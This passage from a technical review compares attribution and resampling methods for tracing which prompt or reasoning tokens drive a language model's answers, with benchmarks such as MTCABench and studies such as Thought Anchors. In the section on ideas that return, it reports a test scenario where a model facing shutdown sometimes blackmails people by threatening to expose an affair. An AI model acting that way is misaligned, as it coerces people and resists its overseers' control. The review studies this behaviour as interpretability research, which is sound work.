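The large gains were on variable tracking, where the model has to work through a chain. Simple retrieval showed little or no improvement in several settings. When Pan and colleagues targeted only the last token on HotpotQA instead of the whole span, recovery fell from 38.4% to 16.1%.

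FlashTrace's reported speed-up of over 130 times was measured with a prompt of 100 tokens and an output of 5,000. It took less than 20 seconds, while IFR, the next fastest method, took more than 38 minutes. The advantage is much smaller when most of the text is in the prompt. On HotpotQA with 4,096 tokens of context, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds and IFR took 12.7. AttnLRP was faster than both, at 2.6 seconds, but its ranking was much worse.

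On the mathematics problems in MATH, FlashTrace's RISE score (lower is better) was 0.348, against 0.354 for IFR. The results for MorehopQA include an experiment on the number of hops:

| Method on MorehopQA | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| IFR, averaged over the answer tokens | 0.146 | 0.228 |
| FlashTrace, no hops | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| FlashTrace, 1 hop | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| FlashTrace, 2 hops | 0.130 | 0.206 |
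| FlashTrace, 3 hops | 0.133 | 0.209 |
| IFR, followed back token by token | **0.116** | **0.193** |

Pan and colleagues write that one hop significantly improves faithfulness, but these figures hardly support that. The first hop made RISE slightly worse and MAS slightly better, and most of the gain over IFR came without any hops. Following the reasoning back one token at a time did help IFR, so recursion can work. Compressing the reasoning into one weighted vector may lose much of the benefit, but it cuts the time from 11.2 seconds to 0.7. Recursion may matter more for variable tracking, but Pan and colleagues didn't publish a comparison of hop counts on those tasks.

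A later method, *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), does better than FlashTrace on most of the same tests without any hops through the reasoning. It compares the model's internal values on the original prompt and on a masked one, and divides the change in the response's log-probability among the prompt tokens. The scores can be positive or negative, and they add up to the measured change. On the 1,243 examples released with FlashTrace, DeltaTrace had a lower RISE on 10 of 13 tasks, including MATH (0.232 against 0.349) and MorehopQA (0.070 against 0.128). FlashTrace did better on the other three, in which the model must give the values of several keys.

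DeltaTrace has an advantage on the deletion test because the test rescores the full response, and DeltaTrace explains exactly that score. But it also recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of the hidden statements on all six retrieval tasks, which the choice of deletion test can't account for.

Most of FlashTrace's tests leave out wrong answers, which are the main concern with snowballing errors. Pan and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA test with wrong answers included, and FlashTrace still beat IFR (0.036 against 0.059 with 2,048 tokens of context), but they didn't report the wrong answers separately. They also note that when many tokens each contribute a little, FlashTrace gives each one little credit and may miss important evidence, and that formatting or connecting words can get more credit than their meaning justifies. In such cases, they advise treating the scores as a rough guide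 to where the evidence is.

### Tokengeist: one turn at a time

An AI agent that books flights or handles refunds may exchange dozens of messages with a customer and software tools before it makes a claim. In Tang and colleagues' example, an airline agent tells a customer that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". An attribution method applied once to the whole conversation gave its highest score to the message just before the claim, in which the booking system confirmed the cancellation. That message doesn't mention insurance, so it can't show whether the claim is right.

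Tokengeist traces the claim through these turns:

| Turn | Who wrote it | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | Agent | The claim about the refund |
| 24 | Agent | The decision that the customer is eligible |
| 23 | Customer | The health reason for cancelling |
| 9 | Booking system | A record with an insurance field |
| 3 | Customer | The user ID that began the lookups leading to the record |

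At each step, a base method such as averaged attention, AT2 or ContextCite scores every earlier sentence. Tokengeist gives each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence and selects the top three turns. It can therefore select a long turn in which only one sentence is relevant.

When the trace reaches a customer message or system instruction, it stops, because the model didn't write that turn. When it reaches an agent message, Tokengeist repeats the scoring with that message as the target and only earlier turns as sources. Tool results have no attention weights to follow because outside software produced them, so Tokengeist adds a fixed link from each result to the agent message that called the tool and continues from there. In the example, this link leads from the insurance record to the lookup that fetched it.

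The trace can go back up to eight links. At the end, Tokengeist removes any link that scores below 85% of the highest-scoring link from the same turn. If a turn's links to three earlier turns score 0.10, 0.09 and 0.05, Tokengeist keeps the first two. With three choices at each of eight steps, a trace could require thousands of runs, but many paths soon merge or reach a customer message. On the shorter conversations, tracing with averaged attention took 0.6 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for a single pass.

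Tang and colleagues call the failure of the single pass "provenance collapse". It is absorption at the level of turns. Once the agent has restated a fact, its later messages can draw on the restatement, and the original source gets little credit.

### The benchmark results

To measure the problem, Tang and colleagues built MTCABench, which has 3,970 target spans in 685 conversations. Each span comes with a reference graph of the turns it depends on. The conversations come from two collections, ConFETTI and TauBench. TauBench is harder. Its conversations average 27 turns, and the longest path from a claim to a source averages 6.9 links, compared with 17 turns and 3.6 links in ConFETTI.

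The table shows mean results over four models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, using averaged attention as the base method. Source recall is the share of original sources that the trace reaches. Edge F1 measures how well the trace's links match the reference graph, penalising both missing and extra links.

| Method | ConFETTI: edge F1 | ConFETTI: source recall | TauBench: edge F1 | TauBench: source recall |
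|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 38.4% | 33.7% | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Single pass with fixed tool links | 56.7% | 52.0% | 30.4% | 16.2% |
| Tokengeist | 70.3% | 91.9% | 52.5% | 86.9% |

Across models and collections, source recall rose from 11–38% to 82–94%. The fixed links account for more than half of the gain in edge F1 on ConFETTI, but almost none of the gain in source recall on TauBench, where the trace has to pass through several agent messages to reach the source.

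Part of this improvement comes from how Tang and colleagues set up the comparison. The single pass is Tokengeist with a limit of one link, so it can return at most three turns, while the full trace can return many more. Source recall also doesn't penalise wrong extra turns. A fairer baseline would let the single pass return as many turns as Tokengeist does. Edge F1 shows that the extra turns aren't all irrelevant, but it also rewards links between intermediate turns, which a single pass can't produce.

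Single-pass attribution got worse both with distance and with the number of links between a claim and its source. The next table gives the share of sources found on TauBench, first by a single pass and then by Tokengeist:

| Links to the source | 1–4 turns back | 5–9 turns back | 10 or more turns back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.1% / 76.0% | 26.2% / 86.1% | 18.6% / 92.8% |
| 2–3 | 21.0% / 66.7% | 10.5% / 73.0% | 3.7% / 91.2% |
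| 4 or more | Too few cases | 6.0% / 87.6% | 0.4% / 95.6% |

Tang and colleagues emphasise the number of links, because the single pass misses even nearby sources when the information came through another message. But distance also matters on TauBench, where the single pass found only 19% of direct sources at least 10 turns back. Tokengeist did better with distant sources than nearby ones, perhaps because several paths lead back to the same early message, such as the one with the customer's ID.

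The benchmark also includes about 100 false or unsupported claims, which are more relevant to early mistakes. In one conversation, a customer asks the agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then says to cancel only the hotel. The agent cancels the flight anyway and reports doing so. The reference graph links this report to the first request, which the agent acted on. For such claims, Tokengeist with averaged attention scored 0.66 on finding the source of the error, against 0.16 for a single pass. It was poor at finding the message the agent should have followed (0.28, against 0.30 for a single pass), which isn't surprising because that message didn't lead to the false claim. Claims that a model invents outright have no source in the conversation.

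### Missed paths and wrong turns

Both methods can lose influence that is spread over many weak paths. FlashTrace drops the credit that hasn't reached the prompt after its last hop, and Tokengeist drops every turn outside the top three. The officer's cap from the previous section illustrates this risk, since its image patch ranked near the top only when VTRACE counted every path. In another image, a model correctly counted two dogs, but Yuan and colleagues found no image patches among FlashTrace's ten highest-scoring tokens.

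MTCABench is unlikely to reveal this problem. Its instructions tell annotators to leave out turns that are merely relevant, so the reference graphs have few links. In a test on 190 held-out targets, keeping three links per turn without the 85% rule gave an edge F1 of 0.49, compared with 0.73 for keeping one link. The extra links did not match the reference graphs, but some may have reflected real, weak influence.

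FlowTracer, the attention-based method from the previous section, doesn't filter paths by their strength. It gives each token $i$ a value $h(i)$ for how much of its influence reaches the answer and rescales the attention weight $W_{ik}$ from token $i$ to a later token $k$:

$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\, h(k) \qquad\qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\, h(k)}{h(i)}$$

Answer tokens have $h = 1$. Even a strong link gets a weight of zero if it doesn't lead to the answer, while a weak link that does lead there keeps some weight. Dong and colleagues designed FlowTracer to give extra weight to high-flow tokens during reinforcement learning, which raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base on five mathematics benchmarks from 39.4% to 43.4%. When Yuan and colleagues compared attribution methods on the visual benchmark MMStar, FlowTracer did slightly worse than FlashTrace, with a deletion area of 0.226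 against 0.204.

Step-by-step tracing also carries errors forward. If Tokengeist misses turn 24 in the airline example, it may never reach the customer's health reason. If each step had a 0.9 probability of finding the right earlier turn and only one path led to the source, the trace would reach a source seven links back only 48% of the time. The measured recall doesn't fall like this, again perhaps because many sources can be reached by several paths.

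Tokengeist can also follow irrelevant information, because it starts from a selected claim but at later steps explains the entire message it has reached. If turn 24 had also mentioned the flight's date, the source of the date could have entered the trace for the refund. Because Tokengeist works with whole turns, it also can't separate an early mistake from its consequences within one message, as in GPT-4's answer about 9791. Tang and colleagues leave sentence-level tracing to future work.

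### What the reference graphs measure

Language models produced nearly all of the reference graphs. GPT-5.4 wrote the first set, and a check found that 18.9% of them had formal defects, such as quotations that didn't appear in the cited turn. Three newer OpenAI models then wrote their own versions, and Tang and colleagues selected one graph per target, mostly by majority vote. For 52 difficult targets, a human chose among the candidates. The released set has no formal defects.

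Three of the researchers also reviewed 100 of GPT-5.4's original graphs and judged 95% to be correct or have only minor problems. This is reassuring, but the later annotators came from the same developer and followed the same instructions, so their agreement may partly reflect shared mistakes. The instructions also require every tool result to depend only on the call that produced it. Tokengeist has the same rule built in, so it gets those links right automatically.

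A more basic limit is that the annotators saw only the conversation. Their graphs show which earlier text contains the information behind a claim, and a program can recover much of this without access to any model's internals. When Tokengeist scored sentences by text similarity to the target, source recall was still 80.7% on ConFETTI and 76.5% on TauBench. But edge F1 was only 37.4% and 14.7%, so text similarity was much worse at finding the intermediate steps.

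The main experiments also take attention weights from a model reading conversations that another source produced. In TauBench, GPT-4.1 wrote the agent messages, and the four smaller models supplied the weights. They show which earlier text a reader model draws on when it processes the refund claim, but GPT-4.1 may have written the claim for another reason, such as a habit from training.

Tang and colleagues tested whether this changes their findings by having Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B rewrite the agent's messages and then explain their own text. Tokengeist again beat the single pass in every comparison. For Llama on ConFETTI, Tokengeist's edge F1 was 83.0%, against 52.5% for the single pass, although the usable targets had shorter paths than average. On 36 of Llama's messages, the attention weights from rereading the text matched those from writing it almost exactly. But when the original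 system prompt was left out, the three highest-scoring turns stayed the same for fewer than 10% of messages. This is a problem for anyone tracing a commercial agent whose system prompt is secret.

Even a model's own attention weights don't show what it would have written if its input had been different. Tokengeist can identify turn 23 as a source of the refund claim, but the agent might have promised a refund whatever reason the customer gave. Testing that would require changing the reason and rerunning the agent from that turn.

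## Resampling: measuring what an early token changed

The most direct way to find out how an early word affected an answer is to run the model again from that word. An experimenter stops the answer at some position, substitutes a different token or sentence, and lets the model continue many times. If 98% of the continuations after "No" conclude that 9791 isn't prime, and only 2% do so after "Yes", the first word largely determined the conclusion. This is regeneration applied to the model's own text instead of the prompt, so it measures a total effect and there is no table of scores to combine.

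### Answers with and without a token

Let $q(w)$ be the probability that the finished answer is $a$ when the token at position $t$ is $w$:

$$q(w) = P(a \mid x, y_{<t}, w)$$

The estimate of $q(w)$ is the fraction of continuations that end in $a$. The simplest measure of effect compares two tokens, as in $q(\text{No}) - q(\text{Yes})$. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, instead compare each reasoning step with what the model would have done on average at that point. For a token, this is

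$$q(w) - v, \qquad v = \sum_{w'} p(w' \mid x, y_{<t})\, q(w')$$

They call the difference the advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. If $p$ is the probability of $w$, and $\bar q$ is the average of $q$ over the other tokens, the advantage equals $(1-p)(q(w) - \bar q)$. It therefore shrinks when the model was likely to choose the token anyway, as these invented numbers show:

| Probability of "No" | Wrong answers after "No" | Wrong answers after other words | Advantage of "No" |
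|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 98% | 2% | 0.38 |
| 0.95 | 98% | 2% | 0.05 |

Replacing "No" would help equally in both rows. In the second row, the wrong answer was already 93% likely before the model wrote anything, so it is better to look for the cause in the prompt than in the output.

When a question has many possible answers, researchers often use the KL divergence between the answer distributions with and without the chosen text:

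$$D = \sum_a P_{\text{without}}(a)\, \log \frac{P_{\text{without}}(a)}{P_{\text{with}}(a)}$$

Du and colleagues object that $D$ doesn't show whether the text made the answer of interest more or less likely, and that $D$ can grow because probability moves between two irrelevant answers.

All these estimates are noisy. With 100 continuations for each version and probabilities near one half, the standard error of a difference is

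$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.07$$

The 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so an experimenter would usually miss a real change from 50% to 60%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 770 continuations per version. The divergence has another problem, which is that noise can only increase it. Two batches of 100 from the same distribution over five reasonably common answers will have a divergence of about 0.04 on average, while a real change from 50% to 60% between two answers gives only 0.02.

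Testing every position makes false alarms likely. In a response of 144 sentences, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about seven sentences by chance. Du and colleagues instead fit a curve made of flat stretches and jumps, and keep a jump only if it exceeds 10 points with at least 95% probability. By this standard, only about 2% of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with thinking mode off changed the probability of its final answer.

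### Searching for forking tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for forking tokens, which are single tokens after which outcomes diverge. They tested GPT-3.5 on about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. For each question, the model first wrote an answer by greedy decoding. At each position in that answer, they took up to ten of the most likely tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash to extract the final answers.

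Averaging over the tokens at a position, weighted by their probabilities, gives one answer distribution per position. The researchers measured how far each distribution was from the first and used a Bayesian test to look for sudden changes. They counted a change when the data favoured at least one jump over none by a factor of more than 9. As described, the averages also weight each sampled continuation by its probability, which would count probability twice because sampling already favours likely continuations.

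In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia". Almost every continuation then ended in "Mia Sara", who was born on 19 June 1967. In its next step, the model also falsely claimed that Mia Sara had appeared in a particular film. This is the pattern of a snowballing error, and resampling identifies the token where it began. This would not be visible from the model's confidence at the end, which was close to 100%, up from about 40% at the first token.

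Some forks were less obvious. In an arithmetic problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by". The tasks also differed widely:

| Task | Answers with a sudden change | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 27% | 0.18 |
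| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Combining facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Story endings | 7% | 0.27 |

The last column estimates survival, the chance that random sampling produces the whole answer without drawing a token that greatly shifts the outcome. With two possible answers, the threshold is a shift of about 42 points. If $h_t$ is the probability of drawing such a token at position $t$, survival should be $\prod_t (1 - h_t)$, so a 2% risk at each of 100 tokens gives a survival of 0.13. The formula printed in the paper is instead one minus the product of the risks, which would stay near 1, but the published curves fall as they should.

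Survival can be low without a sudden change, as in the coin flips, because a risky token that the model didn't choose doesn't affect the later distributions. Both columns are based on 30 samples per token, so they are noisy. When *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) later resampled two questions 1,000 times per position, most of the small fluctuations disappeared, leaving smooth curves with a few sharp changes. The error fell almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as independent sampling predicts.

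### Thought Anchors: resampling whole sentences

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to written reasoning, one sentence at a time. They chose ten problems from the MATH benchmark that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The 20 responses averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, then computed the divergence between the two sets of final answers.

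Resampling from just before a sentence often produces the same sentence in different words. The researchers therefore kept only replacements whose meaning differed, using a cosine similarity of 0.8 between sentence embeddings as the cutoff. They call the result counterfactual importance. The filter removes the factor $(1-p)$ from the comparison but leaves fewer samples. If 95 of 100 replacements repeat the original idea, only five remain, and a proportion estimated from five samples can have a standard error of 22 percentage points. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that the measure becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements remain.

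Sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt, including those that reversed an earlier step, had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. An older test, which interrupts the reasoning and forces an immediate answer, ranked calculations highest. This test can miss the importance of a plan that leads to the right answer only after 20 more sentences.

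In the paper's main example, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It begins by multiplying five digits by four bits to get 20, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, declines over the next few sentences. That chance rises sharply after sentence 13, which proposes converting the number to decimal first. Forcing the model to answer at that point doesn't show the rise, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

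Bogdan and colleagues also measured the effect of a sentence $S_i$ on a later sentence $F$:

$$P(F \text{ appears} \mid S_i) - P(F \text{ appears} \mid \text{a different sentence})$$

A sentence "appears" in a continuation if the continuation contains a sentence with similar meaning. In a problem about page numbers, the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the probability of a later recheck by 32 percentage points. For GPT-4's answer about 9791, the same measure could show how much more often invented factors appear after "No" than after "Yes".

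### From the fork back to the prompt

Once resampling has located the token after which a wrong answer became likely, an attribution method can explain that token alone. For the answer about 9791, only the row for "No" is needed. The samples also provide an alternative token, such as "Robin" for "Mia", so the explanation can be contrastive. Resampling could also replace some of the judgement that Tan and colleagues needed to locate the first wrong token. Neither Bigelow and colleagues nor Bogdan and colleagues computed prompt attributions at the forks they found.

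The approach works best if the answer goes wrong at one point. Du and colleagues sampled 50 continuations at each step of mathematics solutions and classified how the probability of a wrong final answer developed:

| How the wrong answer became likely | Thinking mode off (three Qwen3 models) | Thinking mode on (Qwen3-1.7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Likely from the start | 1–3% | 12% |
| One step made up at least half of the rise | 48–56% | 24% |
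| Gradual rise | 39–46% | 59% |

With thinking mode on, most wrong answers had no single step that accounted for half of the rise. A sudden rise also doesn't always come from an early mistake. In wrong responses, the steps most often responsible were those that stated the final answer. Bigelow and colleagues give a physics example in which the model wrote an equation that works out to 8.9 and then gave the result as 9.8. No earlier error snowballed in that case, so attribution for an earlier token would explain little.

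A prompt's influence can also be spread over many generated sentences. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) selected 40 multiple-choice questions on which a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, made a model more likely to choose the wrong answer. They copied the opening sentences of reasoning the model had written with the hint into a prompt without the hint, then sampled 100 continuations. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. This experiment isolates the part of the prompt's influence that passes through the generated text, which path-summing methods such as CAGE estimate from attribution scores.

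If the hint stays in the prompt, resampling may not find a rise in the answer's probability. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 moral dilemmas with and without a cue about an expert's opinion. Without the cue, 58% of responses contained at least one step that changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points, compared with only 15% with the cue. In a published example, the answer was almost certain before the reasoning began. Finding what caused such an answer requires changing the prompt and regenerating from the start.

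### Ideas that return and sentences that don't fit

Removing a sentence doesn't necessarily remove its idea, because the model may express the idea again a few lines later. The final answer then stays the same, so the sentence appears to have no effect even if its idea was important. Macar and colleagues addressed this by resampling repeatedly and counting how many interventions it took before the idea stopped reappearing, a count they call resilience.

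The test case was a scenario where a model learns that a company plans to shut it down and sometimes responds with blackmail. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four interventions, and removing them hardly changed the outcome, with divergences of 0.001 to 0.003. Plans were harder to remove and had larger effects.

The measure used in this comparison includes only continuations in which the idea never returns, so the result for plans is partly circular. A typical planning sentence proposes an email threatening to expose an affair, and a continuation with nothing similar in it is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever effect the original sentence had. The finding about self-preservation doesn't have this problem, because a model can blackmail someone without mentioning its own survival.

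Replacements can also be too unnatural to have much influence. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences that were handwritten or copied from other responses mostly changed the blackmail rate very little. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point had larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. About a quarter of the handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the text around them, compared with 11% of the model's own.

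Using only natural replacements limits what an experiment can find. The 5% cutoff in the forking-token study excludes a correct word that the model would almost never choose, though a developer may want to know whether that word would have corrected the answer. A step can also be logically necessary but have no measured effect. In Du and colleagues' example of evaluating a logical expression, a strong model works out each part correctly however often it starts again, so no single step changes its chance of success.

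### The cost of running the model again

The number of continuations is the number of positions multiplied by the samples at each. Long responses also have longer continuations, so the number of generated tokens grows with the square of the length. For $n$ samples at every $d$-th token of a response with $T$ tokens, it is roughly

$$n \times \frac{T}{d} \times \frac{T}{2}$$

Resampling takes about 30 million tokens for an average response in the Thought Anchors study. The forking-token analysis used about a million tokens per answer, or $2 at GPT-3.5's prices. *Forking Fast* used 1.77 billion tokens for 100 multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models. By contrast, AttriCoT, the fixed-text method from Wei and colleagues, needs only one forward pass for each step or prompt part.

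Sampling at fewer positions saves money but can miss a fork. With 30 samples per position, the error near forks in *Forking Fast* rose from 0.067 when sampling every fourth token to 0.159 at every sixteenth, then levelled off because the method had effectively missed the change. Pooling samples from neighbouring positions helps more. With five samples at every fourth token, pooling was as accurate as about 25 samples per position without it, but at the largest forks it was slightly less accurate than the raw data.

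If a single jump in probability is responsible for a wrong answer, a developer can find it without measuring the whole curve. They can sample continuations from the midpoint, check whether the wrong answer is already likely there, and repeat with the half that contains the jump. For 144 sentences, this takes about eight rounds, or 800 continuations instead of 14,400. The search could give a misleading result if the probability rises and falls several times.

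Looking only at positions where the next token was uncertain takes even less compute, but is less reliable. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that such positions often offer a choice between near-equivalents, such as "company" and "company's", so high uncertainty about a word doesn't imply uncertainty about the answer.

### How far resampling agrees with attribution scores

Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with two attention-based measures on the same 20 responses. For the first, they selected attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, then averaged the attention each sentence received from later ones. This average is the mean of a generated-text column in an attribution table. Its rank correlation with a sentence's effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling, averaged 0.22 and was positive in 18 of the 20 responses.

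The second measure blocks all attention to one sentence and records how the predictions for each later sentence change while the text stays fixed. Its correlation with the resampled effects was 0.20 overall and 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. The higher correlation at short range makes sense because there is less text between the sentences to carry indirect influence.

Sampling noise lowers these correlations, but it probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement. If half of the variation in the resampled effects were noise, a measured correlation of 0.20 would mean a true one of about 0.28. Bogdan and colleagues regard the agreement as support for both methods, since they measure partly different things. But the agreement is low for someone who wants to replace resampling with scores that take less compute. The comparison also covers only one model and only sentences of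 reasoning, so it doesn't show how well a sum or maximum over prompt tokens would do.

The closest work from 2026 does not test attribution scores against resampling. Wei and colleagues found that AttriCoT beat the attention-blocking measure by up to 15–30% across models on school arithmetic, but their test rescored fixed reasoning. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, showed that attention scores can predict the order in which a program can delete reasoning tokens with the least loss of likelihood, but the model again wrote nothing new. Du and colleagues used resampling as the reference, but they tested the judgement of language models reading the reasoning. On problems from the main datasets, the best model without special training scored only a ninth of the maximum that sampling noise allowed. Models with that training found influential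 steps fairly well in wrong responses but poorly in right ones.
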